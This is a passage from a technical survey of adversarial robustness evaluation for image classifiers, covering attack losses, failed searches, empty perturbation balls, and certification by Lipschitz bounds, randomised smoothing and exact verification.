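The search can also start from a known example of a wrong class. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) run their attack on nonlinear classifiers twice, once from the original input and once from a random point of the opposite class, projected into the allowed region. In toy B, an example of class 2 at (0, 3) projects to (0, 1.2), which is already the best answer. Starting from such an example works just as well with thousands of pixels.

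The most direct remedy is to run the attack separately for each wrong class. A run aimed at class 2 maximises 8x₂ − 8 and ignores class 1, so it goes to (0, 1.2). A run aimed at class 1 goes to (1.2, 0), and the attack keeps whichever result has the lower loss. When the scores are linear, gradient descent solves each run exactly. Per-class runs also help with toy A if the attack keeps every result. At ε = 2, the runs end at (2, 0) and (0, 2), which shrink to sizes of 1 and 1.5. The smaller size is the true minimum distance.

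Targeting every wrong class requires one run per class. *Alternating Objectives* describes an approach by Gowal and colleagues that splits a fixed iteration budget equally between the targets. AutoAttack runs one of its Auto-PGD variants against nine target classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 of the 999 on the full ImageNet.

A targeted attack can fail because it has to raise the score of its target class t above all the others, while the usual margin loss compares t only with the highest of them. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) shows a run on a CIFAR-10 image in which two other classes alternate as the highest-scoring class. Each step lowers the score of one and lets the other rise, and the target never wins. On one defended model, the prediction returned to the same class at least ten times for 226 of 512 images at some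 radius. The paper's alternative loss sums the margins of all classes that score above the target, so one step can lower them together. With this loss, Auto-PGD found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples, depending on the dataset and model. An untargeted attack that runs once per target class can avoid the problem by comparing the target with the true class alone, since any misclassification counts as success.

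### Iteration limits and the edge of the ball

A search may also run out of iterations. Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on 88 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 500 iterations, and on 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a limit of 1,000. The iteration at which a run found its best loss varied widely from image to image and often came after AutoAttack's default limit of 100. They conclude that the default stops many runs too early, and that even their own limits may be too low.

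Auto-PGD stretches its schedule to fit the iteration budget, so a late best point is partly a result of the design, and the timing alone overstates the problem. In a 500-iteration run, Auto-PGD first checks the step size at iteration 110. Croce and Hein observed that with a larger budget, the cross-entropy loss improves more slowly at first but ends up higher. Longer runs therefore find points with higher loss, but once the model misclassifies an image, raising the loss further makes the error more confident without changing robust accuracy. The iteration limit affects robust accuracy only on images for which a longer search would have crossed the decision boundary.

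The benefit of extra iterations also depends on the attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* builds ensembles of minimum-norm attacks by giving each attack as many queries as seem worthwhile. Some attacks get only 100 to 200 of the 1,000 available queries, because running them longer rarely improves the result. For these attacks, the remaining queries are better used on a different kind of search.

Liang and colleagues propose a stopping test instead of a fixed limit. Their solver stops when the point's constraint violation and its estimated error in the optimality conditions are both below 0.01. If it hits an iteration limit first, the user can see that the answer is unfinished. On the ball-constrained problem, the solver can take about ten times as long as Auto-PGD. The test also detects only unfinished runs. In toy B, the point (1.2, 0) satisfies the optimality conditions exactly, so the solver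 could stop there and report success.

The projection itself may also hinder the search. Lin and colleagues argue that the gradient is computed without regard to the ball, so it may keep pointing outside while the errors within the ball lie in another direction. Projection then undoes most of each step. Their attack, Constrained Gradient Descent, lets δ leave the ball but adds a penalty to the loss, the sum of the squared amounts by which pixels exceed their limits. If δ moves beyond a threshold, the attack halves the weight on misclassification, so the penalty has relatively more influence. The threshold shrinks during the run, and rounding and clipping remove any remaining excess.

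With the same loss and the same l∞ limits, this attack found on average 0.3% to 1.3% more targeted adversarial examples than Auto-PGD, in 11% to 19% less time. An untargeted version beat the previous best attack by 0.3% to 2% on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues chose the starting threshold separately for some of the defended models. Leaving the ball wouldn't help in toy B either. A search from the origin would pass (1.5, 0), find an error there, and come back along the same line, because the gradient's x₂ component is always zero.

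### Cross-entropy can favour a correctly classified image

Many attacks optimise cross-entropy instead of L, which, as the previous section noted, can mislead even a perfect solver. Robey and colleagues give an example that works for any number of classes. With ten classes, compare two altered images:

| | True class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | right |
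| Image B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

For image A, the other nine classes have probabilities of 0.09 or 0.10. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, which is much lower for A than for B, so an attack that maximises the loss returns A and misses the misclassified image B. The two losses are close to the limits from the first section, which are at most log 10 for a right answer and at least log 2 for a wrong one. With more classes, the gap between the two losses can grow without limit, because the loss for images like A can reach the logarithm of the number of classes, while the loss for B stays near log 2.

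Robey and colleagues also construct a classifier for which maximising cross-entropy inside an l2 ball misses an adversarial input. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The first class is the true one. At the starting point (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0. For a radius of 0.8, the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It lowers the true class's score to 0.2 and leaves the other two at 0, so the classifier is still correct. A perturbation of about (0.57, 0.57) has the same l2 norm but changes the scores to about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier predicts the third class.

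The cross-entropy is 0.97 for the failed perturbation and 0.92 for the successful one. Moving diagonally instead of straight up raises one rival's score but lowers the other's. Cross-entropy depends on both rivals, while an error requires only one to get ahead. The minimum distance ε* is 1/√2, or about 0.71, but a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy moves straight up at every radius below 1. It therefore finds no error until the radius reaches 1, which overestimates ε* by 41%.

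Their remedy, the best targeted attack (BETA), maximises the margin for each wrong class separately and keeps the result with the largest margin. At each iteration, it takes one gradient step per wrong class on that class's score minus the true class's score, then projects each perturbation into the ball and the pixel range. In the example, the runs for the two wrong classes end at (−0.57, 0.57) and (0.57, 0.57), both errors. BETA therefore deals with the mismatch and the trap in toy B, but not with the problem in toy A, where the class with the largest margin is not the nearest.

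Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with PGD. In an l∞ ball of radius 8/255, its robust accuracy was 45.9% under a 40-step PGD attack and 43.6% under BETA with 10 steps per class. BETA took 90 gradient steps in total and PGD took 40, so the better loss may not account for the whole difference. On nine leading defended models, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack and ran about five times as fast. A targeted version of Auto-PGD with the same number of steps did equally well or very slightly better on every model, which suggests that BETA's success comes mostly from targeting each class and that the choice of optimiser matters little.

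Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, looked for the same mismatch in trained networks. In one case, PGD produced an image with a cross-entropy of 1.196 that the model still classified correctly, with 30% for the true class and 20% for the runner-up. Another perturbation of the same image, within the same limit, had a lower cross-entropy of 1.057 but caused an error, with 35% for the true class and 57% for a wrong one. On a CIFAR-10 model, they found 190 images on which PGD failed but an attack by Carlini and Wagner succeeded. The cross-entropy of PGD's failed images was on average 0.105 higher than that of the successful ones. Liu and colleagues put the frequency of such cases at 1.5% to 3%. The 0.105 difference is an average, so some of the 190 may have been ordinary search failures.

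The mismatch can also affect comparisons between models. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) studies attacks that shift a whole dataset, and finds a CIFAR-10 model with both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack than another. Ranking the two by their worst cross-entropy would put the less accurate model first.

Liu and colleagues propose an attack called Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), which first lowers the true class's probability, then the second-highest probability, the third-highest and so on, leaving more for the leading wrong class. In an l2 ball of radius 1, SDM succeeded on 72.6% of CIFAR-10 images for one adversarially trained model, and Auto-PGD on 72.0%. For a model trained with a different method, MART, the figures were 68.0% and 62.1%. Liu and colleagues write that SDM is the strongest at every radius, but their CIFAR-10 results show Auto-PGD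 slightly ahead at l2 radii of 1.5 and above (93.1% to 92.6% at 1.5). All the models were trained against l∞ attacks, so the gaps may differ for models trained for l2 robustness.

For models trained for l2 robustness, Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between losses. Liang and colleagues compared the two main losses under l2 with Auto-PGD, and also counted an image as robust only if it survived both attacks:

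| Data and radius | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy, margin loss | Robust accuracy, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | 81.81% | 81.06% | 80.92% |
| 100-class ImageNet subset, ε = 4.7 | 42.44% | 44.06% | 40.86% |

On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy missed errors on 0.89% of images that the margin loss caught. On the ImageNet subset, the margin loss did worse, missing errors on 3.2% of images that cross-entropy caught. The margin loss has the better guarantee, but it assumes a perfect solver. With a real solver, cross-entropy can lead the search along a better path, even though its maximum may be in the wrong place. This is a reason to run both losses. *Alternating Objectives* switches between losses during a single run, which beat the single-loss versions on all 25 of the l∞-trained models it tested.

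Cross-entropy's gradient can also become so small, when the model is almost certain of the right answer, that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Dividing the gradient by its length fixes a small gradient but not a zero one. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 model by dividing all its scores by a constant, which changes no prediction. At the original scale, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and PGD was ineffective, but after rescaling, the same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy. They therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it.

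### The case for confident errors

For some purposes, an attacker wants the lowest loss in the ball rather than the nearest error. The main one is transfer, where an attacker who can't see the target model attacks a substitute and hopes the result also fools the target. A minimum-norm perturbation ends on the substitute's decision boundary, but the target's boundary is usually in a slightly different place, so the perturbation may not fool the target.

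In the linear example from the first section, the substitute has w = (3, 4) and b = −2.7, so the smallest successful perturbation of (0.7, 0.9) has size 0.6. Suppose the target has the same weights but b = −2.5. Its loss at the original image is 3.2, and the perturbation of size 0.6 reduces it only to 0.2, so the attack fails. The ball-constrained perturbation at ε = 1 reduces it to −1.8, well below zero, so the attack succeeds.

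Demontis and colleagues, citing earlier work, say it is widely acknowledged that more confident errors transfer better, and that such errors can also get past some defences that hide gradients. They use maximum-confidence attacks in their own study, which covers handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. They also note that these attacks change the input more. A fair comparison of the two approaches must therefore allow both the same radius.

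An input that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence may not fool the target. According to Demontis and colleagues, transfer depends on how sensitive the target is to small changes, how closely the two models' gradients align, and how much the substitute's loss surface varies when its training data change. A complex substitute can have an irregular loss surface, where the search ends in a local optimum that the target doesn't have. Attacks made on a simpler substitute often transfer better.

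## What happens when the ball contains no adversarial input?

When ε is below ε*, a ball-constrained attack still returns a perturbation, but the model classifies the altered image correctly. The test counts the image as robust at radius ε, which follows if the search was perfect. However, the perturbation can point away from the nearest adversarial example, and its loss doesn't measure the distance to that example.

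### Three meanings of "no solution"

An optimisation problem is feasible if at least one δ meets all its conditions. It is easy to confuse three problems here:

| Problem | Conditions on δ | Infeasible when |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the loss in the ball | size at most ε, valid image | never |
| Find an error in the ball | size at most ε, valid image, L(x + δ) ≤ 0 | ε is below ε* |
| Find the smallest error | valid image, L(x + δ) ≤ 0 | no valid image is adversarial |

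Minimising the loss inside the ball is always feasible because δ = 0 satisfies the constraint. A ball-constrained attack therefore returns an input even when the ball contains no adversarial one, so the user has to check the model's answer on that input to learn whether the attack found an error.

Robey and colleagues note that if an attack could maximise the classification error itself, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, every perturbation in an empty ball (one with no adversarial input) would be an equally good solution. The attack loss L does distinguish between these perturbations. Liang and colleagues use a loss minimiser to determine whether the ball contains an adversarial input. They cap the margin loss (−L) at 0.01 so that making an error more confident doesn't improve the objective. In an empty ball, −L stays below zero, so the cap has no effect.

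Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, start from the problem of finding an error in the ball and derive the two standard searches from it. They replace the loss with its linear approximation at x, L(x) + δ·∇L. For the same reason as in the linear example of the first section, the approximate problem has no solution in the l2 ball when

ε‖∇L‖ < L(x).

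To avoid infeasibility, Balda and colleagues keep one of the two conditions and turn the other into the objective. The ball-constrained search keeps the size limit, so its result may not change the model's answer. The minimum-norm search keeps the error condition instead, and the perturbation it finds may be large enough for a person to notice.

The inequality is exact only for a linear loss. In toy B from the previous section (scores of 0 for the true class, x₁ − 1.5 for class 1 and 8x₂ − 8 for class 2), the loss at the origin is 1.5 and its gradient has length 1, so the inequality rules out errors at any radius below 1.5. But (0, 1) is an error at distance 1. If the loss flattens out away from x, the inequality can also fail to rule out errors at a radius where there are none.

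Empty balls arise naturally in classification. Balda and colleagues point out that regression, where a model outputs numbers such as the colours for a black-and-white photograph, has no natural boundary to cross. The attack instead makes the output as wrong as it can. A regression test can have an empty ball only if the tester decides how large an output error counts as a failure.

### The best point in an empty ball

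At ε = 0.8 the ball in toy B is empty, because the nearest error is at distance 1. The lowest loss available through class 1 is 1.5 − ε, and through class 2 it is 8 − 8ε:

| Radius | Lowest loss through class 1 | Lowest loss through class 2 | Perfect ball-constrained answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | (0.8, 0) |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | (0.9, 0) |
| ε = 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.4 | (0, 0.95) |
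| ε = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) |

A perfect search at ε = 0.8 returns (0.8, 0), with a loss of 0.7. Continuing in that direction leads to the boundary with class 1, at distance 1.5. The nearest boundary is in a different direction, and the minimum-loss point lies in that direction only when ε exceeds 6.5/7, or about 0.93. So for most radii at which the ball contains no adversarial input, even a perfect search returns a point in the wrong direction.

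This matters for any method that extrapolates from a failed attack, such as the training method of Ding and colleagues, which extends a perturbation to the boundary. In toy B, their method would start from (0.8, 0) and return (1.5, 0), which is a genuine error but 50% further away than the nearest one. Searching separately for each wrong class and extending every result would help here, because the search for class 2 ends at (0, 0.8) and extends to (0, 1).

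The remaining loss is no better a guide to distance. Suppose one model's loss falls from 1.5 at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, and another's falls from 6.3 at a rate of 7. At ε = 0.8 both have a loss of 0.7 left, but the first model's boundary is at distance 1.5 and the second's at 0.9. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten also multiplies the remaining loss by ten, without moving the boundary.

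Averaging the remaining loss over many images doesn't remove these problems, so a higher average doesn't mean that errors are further away. Ding and colleagues illustrate a related problem in training with an imaginary one-dimensional classifier, where two different updates improve the loss at radius ε by the same amount, but one moves the boundary away from the input and the other moves it closer. With cross-entropy, the average can be high even if the model made no mistakes, because correctly classified images can also have a high loss, as the previous section showed.

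### How failed attacks enter the results

When measuring robust accuracy, a tester counts a failed attack as one more image that the model got right. Measuring distances is harder, because even after a perfect search finds nothing at radius ε, the tester knows only that ε* is larger than ε, not by how much. If the search was imperfect, ε* could still be ε or smaller.

Marro and Lombardi (2023) build this distinction into their definitions in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. When the question is whether the ball contains an adversarial input, an exact attack is one that succeeds if and only if such an input exists, and any other attack is heuristic. If an exact attack fails, the ball contains no adversarial input. Almost all attacks on large networks are heuristic, and proving that a ball contains no adversarial input is hard in general (coNP-complete for ReLU networks).

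Marro and Lombardi also define a minimum-norm attack as successful at radius ε if it returns an error within distance ε. Such an attack can therefore fail at ε = 0.8 by returning an error at distance 1.5. This failure is more informative than that of a ball-constrained attack, because the distance 1.5 is an upper bound on ε*.

Suppose that a tester attacks five images at radius 1. The model already gets one of them wrong, the attack finds errors at distances of 0.4 and 0.7, and it fails on the other two. Robust accuracy is 40%. The average distance depends on what the tester does with the failures:

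| Treatment of the two failures | Mean distance | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| Record a distance of 5 | 2.22 | 0.7 |
| Record an infinite distance | infinite | 0.7 |

Leaving failures out is the worst choice, because it removes the images on which the model may be most robust. It also makes a weak attack look good, since the remaining distances will be small if the attack succeeds only on easy images. The median is safer because it doesn't depend on the value recorded for a failure, as long as that value is large and fewer than half the attacks fail.

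*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) uses the last of these conventions, assigns a distance of zero to images the model already misclassifies, and reports medians. The median is then the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 50%. If more than half the attacks fail, the median is infinite, which means only that the attack was too weak or the radius too small. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) omits the median in such cases, which sometimes occurred with two of the attacks it tests, SparseFool and SaliencyMap.

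*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) gives each failed attack a finite score by replacing its output with a uniform grey image and recording that image's l2 distance from the original. The contest images have 64 by 64 pixels and three colours, so this distance is at most 55.4 if the grey is exactly halfway between black and white. Scores are median distances, to limit the influence of such outliers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an earlier contest that recorded no distances. An attack earned one point for each image on which it fooled a defence, and none if it failed or ran out of time. The organisers scored defences only against attacks that had processed every image.

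A tester can also respond to a failure by enlarging the ball. Cinà and colleagues do this to estimate minimum distances with attacks that search inside a fixed ball. For l2, they start at a radius of 1 and double it after each failure or halve it after each success. Once they have one radius where the attack succeeds and one where it fails, they bisect between them. They split 2,000 queries across ten attack runs, which gives each run about 100 steps if a step takes one forward and one backward pass.

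Some attacks return points outside the ball, and these must not count as successes. Penalty methods, which add a constraint to the objective instead of enforcing it, can do this in both kinds of search. Liang and colleagues tested one called Fast-LPA on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, replacing l2 with a distance based on a network's internal features. With cross-entropy, 73.8% of its final images were outside the ball, and only 3.5% of its attacks produced an error inside it. The balls probably contained adversarial inputs, because Liang and colleagues had found errors at distances far below the radius on 85 images from the same set, and their own solver succeeded on every image with the margin loss.

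### When there is no nearest error

The minimum-norm problem has no radius, so a ball with no adversarial input can't make it infeasible. It has no solution only if the model assigns the true class of x to every valid image. A constant classifier, for example, gives every input the same class. Images of that class have no adversarial example at any distance, and ε* is zero for all other images, so its robust accuracy is 10% at every radius on a test set with ten equally common classes.

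Ding and colleagues trained a model that comes close to this. They used l∞ attacks of radius 24/255 on CIFAR-10, but the training failed, and the model classified only 10.9% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy at radius 32/255 was still 8.7%, while no other model in their main comparison exceeded 3.2%. The least useful model thus scored best at the largest radius, presumably because its output hardly depends on the image.

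For an ordinary classifier, a solution exists, and a tester can usually confirm this without running an attack. Any valid image that the model assigns to a class other than the true class of x is an adversarial input for x, however different it looks, so its distance from x is an upper bound on ε*. The tester can use a correctly classified test image of another class, or the contest's grey image if the model doesn't assign it the true class of x. Bisecting along the straight line from x to the chosen image tightens the bound. In toy B, the point (3, 0) gives a bound of 3, which bisection reduces to 1.5 at the boundary.

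If an attack finds no error even with an unlimited radius, it has almost always missed one that exists. Cinà and colleagues report success rates at an unlimited radius for this reason. On their CIFAR-10 models, one library's version of the attack introduced in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* produced an l2 error for only 38.3% of images within 2,000 queries. Other attacks succeeded on 100%, so errors also existed for the images on which this version failed.

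Targeted searches can be infeasible even when untargeted errors are easy to find, because a model may be unable to output the target class t. Suppose a network reduces each image to one number, h, and gives three classes the scores h, −h and −0.1. The larger of h and −h is never below zero, so the third class never wins. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) studies how this can happen when a model's last layer computes scores for many classes from a small number of features. In its tests on machine translation models, whose classes are words or word pieces, some classes were impossible to produce, but this was uncommon. The paper also suggests that a class the last layer allows may still be very hard to produce if the rest of the network rarely supplies the features it needs.

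A targeted attack on an impossible class fails at every radius, so its failure is not evidence of how robust the model is on x. An untargeted attack that runs once per class can still find an error through such a run if it compares the target only with the true class. In the example, if the first class is the true one, this run lowers h until the third class's score equals the first's at h = −0.1. By then the second class has the highest score, so the run has found an error.

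The minimum-norm problem can also become infeasible if we require a confident error. Suppose the wrong class must lead by at least κ points, so the condition becomes L(x + δ) ≤ −κ. For the two-pixel image (0.7, 0.9) from the first section, no valid image gives the wrong class a lead of more than 2.7. There is therefore no solution for κ = 3, although an ordinary error is only 0.6 away. The wrong class's softmax value is at most 93.7%, so no valid image is misclassified with 95% confidence.

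## How can an empty ball be told from a failed search?

One adversarial input within distance ε proves that the ball isn't empty, and a single forward pass is enough to check that input. Failed attacks, however many, don't prove that the ball is empty, because they may all miss the same input. That requires a proof covering every point in the ball. Methods for constructing such proofs exist, but for many images they are too slow or too weak to reach a conclusion. Testers then rely on checks that can expose a faulty attack but can't prove that a ball is empty.

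### The cost of an exact answer

Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an l2 or l∞ ball contains an adversarial input is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. ReLU networks can compute such formulas, so one can build a network whose adversarial inputs are exactly the satisfying assignments. An attack that never failed would therefore solve 3SAT, for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm.

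An adversarial input in the ball is a short, easily checked proof that the ball is not empty. Empty balls are not known to always have a proof of this kind. If they did, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

These are worst-case results. Marro and Lombardi chose networks that suited the proof, without asking how likely training is to produce them. Some classifiers are also easy to analyse. The linear classifier of the first section can be analysed with a formula. For classifiers that threshold a degree-two polynomial, Marro and Lombardi cite a polynomial-time algorithm that always either finds an adversarial input or proves that none exists.

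For neural networks, one has to choose between a fast method and one that is certain to give an answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified robustness, call a program that tries to prove robustness a verifier. A complete verifier produces a counterexample whenever the ball isn't empty, while an incomplete one may return "unknown". They also point out that a proof of robustness shows only that the model's prediction stays the same throughout the ball, even if that prediction is wrong. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof covers the chosen radius.

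### Lipschitz bounds

The proofs that need the least computation use the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a function can change with distance. If a rival class's score is g below the true class's score, and the gap can't shrink by more than K per unit of distance, the two scores can't become equal within a distance of g/K. The smallest g/K over all the rivals is therefore a lower bound on ε*. This is the formula for the linear classifier, with the worst possible rate in place of the constant one.

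In toy B from the third section, class 1 is 1.5 points behind and gains at most 1 point per unit of distance, so catching up takes a distance of at least 1.5. Class 2 is 8 points behind and gains at most 8 per unit, so catching up takes at least 1. The lower bound is the smaller of these, 1, which is exactly the minimum distance. If we know only a single constant for all the rivals, it has to be 8 to cover the fastest, and the bound becomes the smallest gap divided by that constant, 1.5/8, or about 0.19. This bound is still valid, but it no longer proves that the ball of radius 0.9 is empty.

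The standard certificate is even weaker in this example. Brau and colleagues state it for l2 as the score gap divided by √2·K, where K now limits how fast the whole list of scores can change. The factor √2 allows for the true class's score falling while a rival's rises. In toy B the true class's score never changes, so the factor is unnecessary and lowers the bound from 0.19 to 0.13.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. The product is never below the network's true constant, but it can be far above it. For example, if one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and divides x₂ by 10, and the next does the reverse, each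 has a constant of 10 and the product is 100. Together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the certificate is a hundred times smaller than it could be.

Designers avoid this waste by building networks from layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Designers then train the network for large score gaps, because the certified radius is proportional to the gap. Computing the certificate takes one forward pass.

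Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary one, ResNet-56, around a CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's score gap is 10.2, but it shrinks to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24. A large score gap is therefore not evidence of robustness unless one also knows how fast it can shrink.

The method doesn't suit every architecture. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

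An error in the program that computes a certificate can also make the certificate wrong. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial inputs existed within that distance. The power method, a common way to estimate how much a matrix can stretch a vector, can also make a certificate wrong. Its estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and too large a certified radius.

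### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the model before certifying it. It makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer. If a noisy copy gets that answer with probability p, and p is above one half, the answer can't change within an l2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. For p = 0.99 it is 1.16.

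The formula is another Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p) can't change faster than 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original model does. The answer keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) reaches zero, so dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by this rate gives R. The method works with very large models because it doesn't require any knowledge of the original model's layers.

The proof applies only to the smoothed model, though. Suppose the original model is wrong only in a small region at distance 0.1 from the image, and 1% of the noisy copies fall there. Then p is 0.99 and the smoothed model's certified radius is 1.16, but the original model's minimum distance is still 0.1. So we can't use a smoothing certificate to explain why an attack on the original model failed.

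Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a sample. *RRISE* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which replaces p with a lower confidence bound. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use 10,000 noisy copies and allow a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.99931, which caps the radius at 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the cap rises only to 3.8σ.

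In their CIFAR-10 results, a model with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 35.3% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1, because its certificates cannot exceed 0.8. More noise raises this cap but makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 1, certified accuracy at radius zero is 48.0%, compared with 86.6% at σ = 0.25.

Sun and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each image. They prove that the formula still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified ball. A second smoothed model picks the level and has its own certified radius, within which its choice doesn't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two. On CIFAR-10, their fine-tuned system certifies 8.8% of images at radius 1.75, where a model with σ = 0.5 certifies none, but at radius 0.5 it certifies 45.3%, fewer than the 49.5% for that model.

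Sampling is also slow. On one graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ordinary smoothing and 23 seconds for their own method. According to *RRISE*, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image.

### Exact verification

Exact methods rely on a ReLU network being linear in any region where no ReLU switches between zero and positive output. Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a binary variable that records whether its output is zero or positive. For each rival class, the solver then minimises the true class's score minus the rival's over all inputs in the ball. If every minimum is above zero, the ball is empty.

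Checking every combination of the variables would take far too long, so solvers use branch and bound. Take an example with one input value that starts at 0, a radius of 1, and the loss

L(δ) = 0.4 − ReLU(δ) + ReLU(2δ).

This loss never falls below 0.4, so the ball is empty. To prove it, the solver first replaces the ReLUs with straight-line bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(δ) is at most (δ + 1)/2, while ReLU(2δ) is at least 0 and at least 2δ. These bounds guarantee only that the loss is at least −0.1, and because that value is negative, they don't prove that the ball is empty.

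The solver then splits the ball at δ = 0, where the first ReLU switches. On the positive side, that ReLU equals δ, so the loss is at least 0.4 − δ + 2δ, which is never below 0.4. On the negative side, the ReLU equals 0, and the loss is again at least 0.4. Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof. If one of them had stayed negative, the solver would have split that half again at another ReLU. It would have stopped early if it had found a point with a loss of zero or less, because that point is an adversarial input.

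Each split can double the number of pieces, so 20 undecided ReLUs can produce about a million pieces. Marro and Lombardi ran the exact solver MIPVerify on networks with only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. On average, it failed to find the distance to within its tolerance for 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images. The whole experiment, which also included ordinary attacks, took about 45,000 core-hours. These were l∞ distances, so the times for l2 could differ.

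The l2 norm causes a further problem for the fast bounding methods that most large-scale verifiers use. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SDP-CROWN* that these methods first enclose the ball in a box with sides of length 2ε. The corners of the box are √n times as far from the image as the surface of the ball (55 times for a CIFAR-10 image), and the resulting bounds can be too loose by the same factor. Splitting helps when the radius is small, because few ReLUs then switch inside the ball, but it can fail completely at larger radii.

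Chiu and colleagues derive their bounds from the ball itself, with one extra parameter per layer. They compared several verifiers on a CIFAR-10 network with 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 neurons. Three leading methods based on the box, two of which also use splitting or extra constraints, certified between 2.5% and 6% of images and took up to 289 seconds per image. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5% in almost no time, and the new method certified 63.5% in 73 seconds per image. The new method is incomplete, so an image it doesn't certify may or may not have an adversarial input in the ball.

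### The bracket around the minimum distance

A certificate and an attack on the same model bound ε* from opposite sides:

certified radius ≤ ε* ≤ distance found by the attack.

If the test radius is below the certified radius, the ball is empty. If it is at least as large as the distance the attack found, the ball contains an adversarial input. For radii in between, these two results don't determine whether the ball is empty. For toy B, the shared constant gives a lower bound of 0.19 on ε*, and the gradient search that follows class 1 gives an upper bound of 1.5. Separate constants raise the lower bound to 1, and a search aimed at class 2 reduces the upper bound to 1, so ε* is exactly 1.

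The same logic applies to a whole test set. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both for one version of its Lipschitz-bounded network, BRONet, with AutoAttack as the attack:

| Data | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Undecided images |
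|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 29.2% | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 72/255 (0.28) | 19.7% | 31.7% | 12.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 108/255 (0.42) | 12.3% | 27.5% | 15.2% |

These perturbations are small, with the largest radius equal to a change of 108 brightness levels in one colour of one pixel. Even so, for more than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, the certificate can't prove that the ball of that radius is empty and the attack can't find an adversarial example in it. The figures don't show how many of these balls are empty but have certificates too loose to prove it, and how many contain an adversarial example that the attack missed.

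The bracket can also reveal faulty software. An attack that finds an adversarial input inside the certified radius proves the certificate wrong, as happened with GloRo. BRONet's figures pass this test, since accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy in every row.

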